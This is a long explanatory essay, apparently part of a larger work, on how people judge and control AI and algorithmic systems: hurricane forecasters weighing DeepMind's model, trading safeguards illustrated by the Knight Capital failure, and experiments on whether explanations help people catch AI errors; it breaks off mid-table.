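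The forecasters could often see the model's output before they issued their own forecasts, so this does not compare a machine with people working without it. Their position forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's. In hindsight, they gave it too little weight, much like people given advice in laboratory studies. But when the 2025 season started, the model had no track record to justify giving it more weight, and the output of some AI models did not reliably arrive in time to be used.

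Forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. When a model's predicted track swings from one side of an island to the other and back every six hours, officials can't plan an evacuation around it. The Center therefore moves its forecast gradually until a shift is clearly real. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest position errors, but its track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who analysed the forecasts, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, an advantage that average error does not capture.

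By October 2026 the National Hurricane Center was prepared to follow DeepMind's model closely. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center's forecasters predicted from their first bulletin that Isaias would reach Category 2 on the five-step hurricane scale, while many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Conventional models had at first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's track best, but the Center's blended forecast predicted its strength more accurately.

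### Coming to trust a model without its reasons

Before DeepMind's model came into use, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about how they judge new tools for *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. Each forecaster assessed one of two experimental AI products, which predicted either severe hail or storm type. They rated the product's trustworthiness after a short introduction, then read about its training, developers and past performance, among other things, and sorted each item by whether it raised or lowered their trust. Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters build trust over time rather than deciding at first sight.

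Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. Some forecasters cared little about how developers had built a product and much more about how well its predictions held up. The researchers collected opinions about prototypes and did not observe forecasters at work. Those opinions do match Google DeepMind's account, in *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), of forecasters at the Center spending months checking the model before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025.

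To learn from a record, forecasters have to allow for how hard the storms were to predict. The Center does this by calculating skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical forecast based on a storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms. Measured against it, the skill of the Center's three-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic rose to 50 per cent in 2025, from 43 per cent over the previous five years. The forecasts' average error grew from 10.9 to 15.8 knots, but the baseline's error grew more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, because so many storms strengthened suddenly. Without the baseline, forecasters could easily have blamed themselves or a new model for the larger errors.

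They also compare AI models with physics-based ones. Hogsett argues that the two kinds complement each other because they make different types of error. But as with the planner and her sales model, the benefit of combining forecasts depends on how independent their errors are, and the errors here are not fully independent. DeepMind's model takes its starting snapshot from the European weather centre's physics-based system, and it was trained on historical data that physics-based models helped to produce. If the snapshot puts a storm in the wrong place, the AI forecast and the European one can both go wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

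Michael Brennan, the Center's director, gave KSL several reasons for relying on the model during Isaias. It had performed well, its forecasts had changed less from run to run than those of the physics-based models, and the Center knew what data it was trained on because it had helped Google train the model on its own hurricane records. The good record is the strongest of these reasons. Steadiness is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake every six hours. Lowell had also shown a month earlier that this model was not always steady.

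Forecasters who know the physics behind a model cannot always explain its errors either. The American GFS, one of the main physics-based models, had its worst hurricane season in more than two decades in 2025. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (Lowry, 2025) reported that November that the reason was not clear. Much of the error came from Hurricane Melissa, which the model forecast to turn away too soon, but that does not explain why it got the storm wrong. Franklin still considers AI models harder to use because, as he says in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), they are not tied to physics and can produce any answer that past data seem to support. A forecaster who knows the equations can at least rule out some answers as impossible.

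Explanations may make such models easier to accept. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) added explanations to a rainfall model and found that users trusted it more and considered it more useful for decisions. Laboratory experiments have more directly tested the separate question of whether people given explanations catch more of a model's errors.

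### Knowing when a forecast is likely to fail

In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricanes' tracks better than the centre's conventional model, but its wind forecasts were no better than the simple baseline. Lowry attributes the wind errors largely to coarse historical data and to training that minimises error, which together made the model's predicted hurricanes weaken too quickly. A forecaster who knows this can use the model's tracks and disregard its wind speeds, even though she can't explain why it predicts that a particular storm will head towards Jamaica. In August 2026 the centre began applying a correction to the finished forecast, which cut the wind error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

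In 2025 DeepMind's model was the best at estimating, two or three days ahead, the chance that a storm would intensify rapidly, meaning that its winds would increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It was poor at this at shorter range. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, scored wind forecasts for storms that intensified rapidly by dividing correct predictions of rapid intensification by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The official forecasts scored higher than every model, including DeepMind's, so in this case the forecasters added something to the advice they received.

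A track record shows how well a model usually does, but a forecaster also needs to judge how far to trust it today. One guide is an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If nearly all of them agree, small errors in the starting data probably don't matter much. DeepMind's model produced 50 such forecasts for each storm in 2025 and can now produce 1,000. Five days before Melissa reached Jamaica, the model gave an 80 per cent chance of landfall at Category 5, the top of the scale. But the Center's forecasters predicted a Category 4 storm at that stage, according to NOAA, the Center's parent agency, and moved to Category 5 almost three days before landfall.

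Agreement among the forecasts in an ensemble can mislead, because they all come from the same model. If the training data contained too few storms of some kind, a thousand runs may share the same mistake. The forecaster can check whether close agreement usually came with small errors in the past, but she has few comparable cases for an unusual storm.

Even a whole season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 covers 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storm six hours apart, so one badly predicted hurricane can account for a large part of the average. Hogsett sensibly warns against judging a model by a single success or failure. Developers can also update AI models in months or even weeks, Lowry notes, whereas traditional models get an update once a year at best. A forecaster may therefore be relying on the record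 of a version that is no longer running. Running the new version on old storms is a fair test only if developers kept those storms out of its training.

Sales staff also have trouble checking their forecasts because sales records don't include unmet demand. If a shop sells all 15 of its handbags, the records don't show how many customers left without one. An allocator who cut the order from 20 to 15 can look at those records and conclude that she was right, even if the shop could have sold 20. The Center doesn't have this problem because it can see where a hurricane went, whatever it had forecast.

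The Center's forecasters also have current information about the storm. Dan Brown, its operations chief, points out that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. If a plane flying through the eye measures stronger winds than those in the model's starting data, the forecaster has a specific reason to doubt that run's wind forecast, even though she doesn't know how the model produced it.

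## What control do people keep in automated trading?

In most securities trading, people keep control mainly through what they set up beforehand and through their power to stop the system. Software both decides on each trade and carries it out, so nobody can reject an individual decision the way a hurricane forecaster can doubt a model's output and publish something else.

Suppose a trading firm's program tracks a share priced at 20.00. The exchange publishes an electronic order book, a running record of buy and sell orders. Buy orders build up, which suggests that the price is about to rise, so the program buys 500 shares at 20.01 and sells them moments later at 20.04, making a profit of 15. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, use a strategy like this to illustrate how trading algorithms work, but say it may now be too simple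 to make much money. The purchase goes through five steps.

| Step | What the software does | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads the order book | Chooses and tests the data sources in advance |
| Prediction | Estimates that the price will rise | Writes or trains the model and approves it, over weeks or months |
| Order | Decides to buy 500 shares at 20.01 | Sets the usual size of a trade in advance |
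| Risk check | Compares the order with the firm's limits | Sets the limits in advance |
| Execution | Sends the order to the exchange, which matches it with a seller | Watches the firm's total holdings, and can cancel unfilled orders or switch the system off within seconds or minutes |

The fastest systems respond to a change in the order book within millionths or billionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen. If the first four steps take ten millionths of a second, the program could run through them 25,000 times in that period.

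Funds that hold shares for weeks are under less pressure to trade quickly, so a manager may have time to look at a proposed trade. Whether she can judge it depends on what she knows about the model that proposed it.

### Written rules and learned ones

In older automated systems, a trader explained a strategy to developers, who turned it into code, so somebody at the firm could say why the program bought when it did. A machine-learning system learns its rules from data. Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people where Min and Borch did fieldwork, has traded only with such systems since 2014. When Min and Borch published their study, most trading algorithms still followed rules that people had written.

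The difference matters most when markets change suddenly. Suppose a trader uses experience of calm days to write the rule "buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders by three to one". If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, the trader knows that the rule may no longer hold and can suspend it. If a machine learned the rule, the staff may not know which conditions it depends on. In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, Borch (2022) uses the term "knowledge risk" for the harm that can come from using or lacking certain knowledge. Borch compared the two kinds of system through 213 interviews and concluded that machine learning changes this risk, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically.

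Borch also describes trading as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates decisions to another (the agent) who may have different goals and usually knows more about the situation. Owners of trading firms have always faced this problem with human traders, but they could ask the traders to explain a strategy. When a machine has produced the strategy, the traders may not know how or why it arrived at its rules, so the owner may have nobody who can explain it. Borch argues that machine learning therefore makes the problem worse and also changes its form.

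Regulators have begun to describe the use of AI agents as delegation. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a speech on AI agents in finance given that November by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall spoke of a "new age of delegation", but pointed out that neither delegation nor the risk of an agent pursuing the wrong goals is new. He called for governance, transparency and accountability, but did not think new regulations were needed.

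### What counts as understanding a trading model?

Firms adopt machine learning to become less uncertain about markets, but they can end up uncertain about the model instead. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, call this "critical model uncertainty", meaning that people cannot explain how and why a model reaches its predictions. They drew on 182 interviews, including 45 with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. Much of this material comes from the same fieldwork as Min and Borch's 189 interviews, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

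A model builder at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that senior management refused to use the best model the team had ever produced because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. The model had done well over ten years of backtests, which simulate trading on past data. Hansen and Borch add that the asset managers Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque.

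The managers reasonably worried about overfitting, which happens when a model fits the accidents of past data so closely that its apparent success will not continue. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking excellent over the past ten years by luck, about ten will look excellent. Managers would reject one of these strategies if they could see that it relied on a coincidence. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning interviewees raised concerns about overfitting.

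Hansen and Borch argue that opacity makes overfitting harder to detect, but the usual test they describe, running the model on data not used to train it, requires no explanation. The test becomes less reliable if developers keep revising the model until it passes, because they are then fitting it to the test data too. It also needs plenty of data, which finance often lacks. An interviewee in Svetlova and Arnoldi's *The end of theory?* (2026) said that financial data sets typically contain only a few hundred relevant observations. When data are this scarce, asking for an explanation is a sensible extra check, even though it may lead the firm to reject a good model.

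Many model builders avoid the problem by keeping their models simple. Hansen (2020), in *The virtue of simplicity*, found that they often appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle of adding nothing unnecessary. They felt they understood a model if they grasped its basic logic and could interpret its output, and did not expect to account for every detail. Meeting this modest standard does not guarantee good decisions. The allocators at the fashion company understood their simple sales rule at least that well, but lost revenue by overruling it.

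Other firms accept a complex model and try to make sense of it afterwards. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied how one trading firm tried to explain the predictions of its deep neural network, a model that passes data through many layers of calculation. They found that the effort was partly anthropomorphic, describing the machine in human terms, and partly technomorphic, describing people in machine terms. They compare the relationship to companionship between people and animals, which suggests an understanding that comes from familiarity. A dog's owner can learn how the dog reacts to the doorbell without knowing what it is thinking, but may have no idea how it will react to an earthquake. Likewise, staff who know a trading system only through its past behaviour have little basis for predicting what it will do in a market unlike any they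 have seen it trade in.

Several of Svetlova and Arnoldi's 22 interviewees said they had dealt with the problem by using explanation tools, which list the factors behind an output. Another interviewee said that such a list may not show how a factor mattered. A model that predicts loan defaults might list "length of employment" without indicating whether the applicant had been in the job too long or not long enough. Svetlova and Arnoldi conclude that the tools identify correlations but not causes. A trader who learns that trading volume contributed to a decision to sell still cannot tell whether the pattern is likely to last.

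People can sometimes check a model's output without any explanation. Hansen and Borch describe a European clearing bank, which settles trades and lends clients money to make them. The bank handled between eight and ten million transactions a day, and its risk team built a neural network to flag unusual ones, such as when a client whose program normally makes one trade a second suddenly makes 10,000. Staff can then phone the client to ask whether it has changed strategy or has a fault. The answer settles whether the alarm was justified, regardless of why the model raised it. The bank still has to test the model, because the calls can't reveal faults that the model fails to flag. Hansen recalls that when a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank was asked at a 2018 conference why the team had run so few tests on a model of this type, the reply was "because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

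### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. This is one of the best-documented failures in automated trading, though it involved no learned model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, gives the details.

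Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

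In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to update one server, and nobody checked the work. On that server the setting still activated Power Peg, which no longer had anything to make it stop.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began trading. If a customer had asked for 500 shares, it bought the 500 and then kept buying. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did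 not own in 74 others. A competitor soon took over the firm.

Senior staff saw large holdings building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The holdings appeared in an account that collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

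Knight's staff therefore noticed the problem but could not control it effectively. The firm had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose it first. People had written every line of SMARS and could in principle read it, yet the team could not find the fault in time. A neural network would have no faulty line to find, so waiting for a diagnosis before stopping it would make even less sense.

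An automatic limit could have blocked Knight's orders before anyone diagnosed the fault. Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted holdings built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. The SEC also points out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown that the program was buying far more than customers had asked for, though not why.

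### Controls that work without reasons

Trading firms use several safeguards that do not depend on anyone knowing why a system wants to trade:

- Position and capital limits cap what a firm may hold or put at risk, and can block any order that would exceed the cap.
- Pre-trade checks reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that seem to duplicate earlier ones.
- Staged release means testing a strategy on past data, then trading small amounts and increasing them gradually.
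- A shut-off function, or kill switch, cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders at once.

These controls work equally well on a hand-written rule and a neural network, but somebody has to connect them properly. Knight had released its new code to a few servers at a time, but this did not help because nobody compared the servers afterwards.

The law already required some of these controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or are clearly wrong. A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked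 as intended. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European law MiFID II, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. Firms must also test and monitor their systems. Min and Borch note that the law does not define terms such as "suitable" and "effective", so a firm could formally comply without making markets much safer.

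Even a well-prepared firm can take time to use a kill switch. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital relied on to monitor its trading in the United States. The trading system kept working because it sat in the exchange's data centre near Chicago, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough and, after almost 30 minutes, shut the system off, although nothing had gone wrong with the trading itself.

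Min and Borch believe that most firms would react much faster to a critical fault. But Knight lost control of its trading for only 45 minutes, and Min and Borch conclude that firms may need extensive automatic safeguards as well as people ready to intervene. Tyler Capital's head of trading showed good judgement about monitoring by treating the loss of a clear view as reason enough to stop. But the system traded without full supervision for much of those 30 minutes.

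Limits and switches cap the damage a system can do, but they do not show whether its trades are good. A learned model could lose a little money every day without breaking a limit. Its predictions may also get worse as markets change, which specialists call model drift. Firms look for drift by comparing a model's recent data and results with earlier ones. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that drift can happen very quickly and that staff often cannot catch it early enough. Staff have to combine past data with their own experience to judge whether a model is drifting. These firms therefore still need people who understand markets, even if nobody fully understands the model.

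### When every firm stops at once

A control that protects one firm can make matters worse for the whole market. Min and Borch illustrate this with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour. According to the official report, the crash began when a mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. Other firms' programs predicted from this selling that prices would fall further, and sold too.

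Meanwhile, technical problems at the New York Stock Exchange delayed some of its public price data by more than 20 seconds on average. Many firms' programs compared this data with the faster data they bought directly from exchanges, and stopped trading when the two did not match, in case the prices were false. This was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a falling market. The regulators did not think these pauses played a dominant role in the crash, though later researchers argued that the data problem was critical.

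Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level, can have a similar effect. Suppose firm A's program will sell a share at 98, firm B's at 96 and firm C's at 94. If A's sale pushes the price down to 96, B's program sells, and that may push the price low enough for C's to sell as well. No firm can see the others' stop-loss orders in advance, so none can foresee the chain of sales.

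Min and Borch explain such events with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. On this account, a firm that fully understood its own algorithm still could not predict a crash, because a crash depends on how thousands of programs respond to one another. Explaining each model on its own would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

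Exchanges can pause trading for everyone. During the Flash Crash, prices recovered after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds, and US regulators later strengthened circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically. But earlier halts on the New York exchange had not calmed the market. Min and Borch also suggest stronger rules to keep market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, trading through a crisis. They acknowledge that these rules would conflict with a firm's need to use its kill switch.

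### How well do firms understand their AI?

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate finance in the UK, surveyed 118 firms about their use of AI. Three quarters were already using it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Svetlova and Arnoldi report that only 34 per cent of firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI they used, and 46 per cent a "partial understanding". The firms assessed themselves, and a firm with one simple model can more easily claim complete understanding than a bank with hundreds of complex ones.

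The two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Legal 500 reports that 86 per cent of the survey's 196 respondents used AI. The rise since 2024 is uncertain because the mix of firms was different and the questions were somewhat different. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned systems. Older kinds of algorithm, however, have executed trades by themselves for years.

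Many firms also depend on AI systems from outside suppliers. These made up 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, and 81 per cent of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to manage the risks. Some may also run their own tests. They have good reason to, because suppliers often change their systems at short notice, as members of an industry group noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

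According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants in its late 2025 meetings with banks and insurers wanted to move away from requiring that a model be explainable before it is used. They thought it was no longer tenable to focus on how a complex model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. The hedge fund managers who rejected their team's best model had taken the opposite view a few years earlier. The firms at the roundtables had an interest in lighter requirements, but the failure at Knight supports part of their argument, since automatic limits would have helped more than a better explanation of the code.

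The FCA's findings suggest that firms do not always carry out this monitoring. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms that year. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that many firms were investing too little in governance, and that some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their systems and have a fallback if those systems fail. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the guidance creates no new rules, but a firm should be able to say who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.

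Private investors have far less protection when they take advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA found that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing. It also found that only 40 per cent of consumers realised they would have no recourse if they acted on such advice. Private investors can still refuse any trade, which a supervisor of high-speed trading cannot do. But they usually have no test results for the chatbot's investment advice, and a broker's pre-trade checks would not stop them putting a modest sum into a bad investment.

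## Do explanations help people catch the system's errors?

A loan officer or a radiologist can review each recommendation before acting on it, which nobody can do with a trading program's orders. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help such people decide which recommendations to reject. If they do, people who see explanations should accept more of a system's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones. Researchers have to measure both, because an explanation that only makes the system more convincing will also increase acceptance of correct recommendations.

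### More agreement, same accuracy

Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications using a system that makes the correct recommendation for 80 of them. She can only approve or refuse each one, so her decision is correct whenever she follows a correct recommendation or rejects an incorrect one.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows, out of 80 | 64 | 68 | 72 |
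| Wrong recommendations she follows, out of 20 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| Total agreement with the system | 76 | 84 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanation, she agrees with the system eight more times, but the system is wrong in four of those cases, so her accuracy doesn't improve. The informative explanation hardly changes how often she agrees, but she ends up more accurate than the system.

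How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow two thirds of its recommendations. Those people could be right anywhere from a third of the time to every time. In the paper's pilot study, 121 people judged loan applications, and some of them were shown the profit or loss the system predicted from each choice. Those participants tended to follow the system more, especially when it was wrong.

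A rise in accuracy can also mislead, because people can become more accurate without catching any of the system's errors. The loan officer would go from 72 correct decisions to 80 if she simply obeyed the system. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a system that provided explanations. The system alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

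### Early disappointments

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people could not improve much just by following it. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in law-school admissions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every item whether they had been right.

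On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88 per cent of the time, not significantly different. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than people or the AI alone, and explanations again made no significant difference.

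On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects that the averages didn't show. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

The explanations gave people little they could use to check the AI's answers. For the logic questions, a researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, so wrong answers came with arguments much like those for right ones. Only 2 per cent of the participants whose comments the team analysed for that task reported using the explanations to check the AI. Highlights have a similar weakness. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may never reach the complaint.

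In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are better at catching a model's errors when the model is simple enough to follow. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. One version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these figures and others saw only the predicted price. A second version used eight features. The researchers picked flats for which the two versions gave the same price, so that in nearly every case only the presentation differed.

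People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow their model's predictions any more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, even on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see that each bathroom added $350,000 had what they needed to spot the error. Yet in three of the four experiments, they corrected it less than people who saw only the price. (At the fashion company, staff had the opposite problem and overruled a simple model too readily.)

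The exception was the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimate for every flat before they started using the model. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a clear difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat. The warning's success fits that idea, but the warning also told people to take the unusual combination into account, which could have helped whatever the cause.

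The researchers used the visible figures to work out which flats the model would get wrong. They understood regression, had plenty of time and were looking for a fault. Seeing a model's workings may therefore be more useful to someone testing it than to someone using it to price a flat.

In a later experiment with 274 people, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared advice given without an explanation with advice explained by highlighted features, similar past cases, or both. None of the explanations improved people's reliance on the AI. People whose explanations included past cases relied more on wrong advice, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

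### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is often a choice rather than a fixed weakness of the human mind. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right, though not necessarily consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading an argument about a logic question takes as much effort as answering the question, people have no new reason to check.

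The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often whether or not they could see the path. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see it. Solving a maze that size takes a long search, but it is easy to follow a proposed path and see whether it hits a wall.

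The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), it helped no more than giving no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, though, and the colouring practically showed them the error. Software would also have to detect illegal moves to add the colouring, so it could simply reject the answer instead.

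The account also depends on what people gain by checking. In the fourth study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. At the lower rate, someone who always follows an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8 cents per maze on average. Correcting every error through checking would add 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher rate. Participants did accept fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

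In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found the reverse in a study of 52 people. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. Johnson raised the stakes for roughly half of them by promising a larger bonus and describing the disease as life-threatening. This group took longer over each case than the others but followed more of the wrong advice.

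Johnson's participants saw no explanations, which may account for the difference. Higher stakes can make people willing to check, but if they have no good way to do so, the extra time may only make them doubt themselves. The lack of explanations can't fully explain the difference, because in the maze study a higher bonus reduced overreliance whether or not people saw a path. But people who saw no path could still solve the maze themselves, whereas Johnson's creatures were hard to diagnose even with time. Both studies were small and they set their bonuses differently, so neither is conclusive.

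### An answer that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize the maze result. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a long search to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking along each border.

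On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for the decision at hand. A clear path through a maze proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit by another method and drew the path afterwards. But no explanation, not even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind the prediction, would let a judge check whether someone will reoffend, because that depends on what he does later.

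An unbroken path through a maze proves that the system chose the right exit. But even here, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the exit wrong, because another route might still lead to it.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not clearly have this effect in any of the other 24. In three of those, people who saw explanations did outperform both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

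Such a clean split calls for some caution. Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were known, and the criterion "allows verification" leaves room for judgement. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone.

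The condition may also be too strict for someone like the sales planner. She can't verify a forecast of 1,400 chairs in March, but if an explanation attributes 350 of them to last April's promotion, she can check that part because she knows the promotion won't be repeated. In the online demand-forecasting experiment, knowing which inputs the algorithm used also helped people reduce their errors, though that is an easier standard to meet than doing better than either the person or the algorithm alone. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that a list of factors sometimes exposes an obvious mistake.

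### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The best evidence that explanations help people doing their own jobs comes from two experiments with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for faults in pictures of 200 circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and about half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

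The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty boards that people caught and the share of sound boards that they passed. Both shares count equally, even though there were 172 sound boards and only 28 faulty ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
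| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
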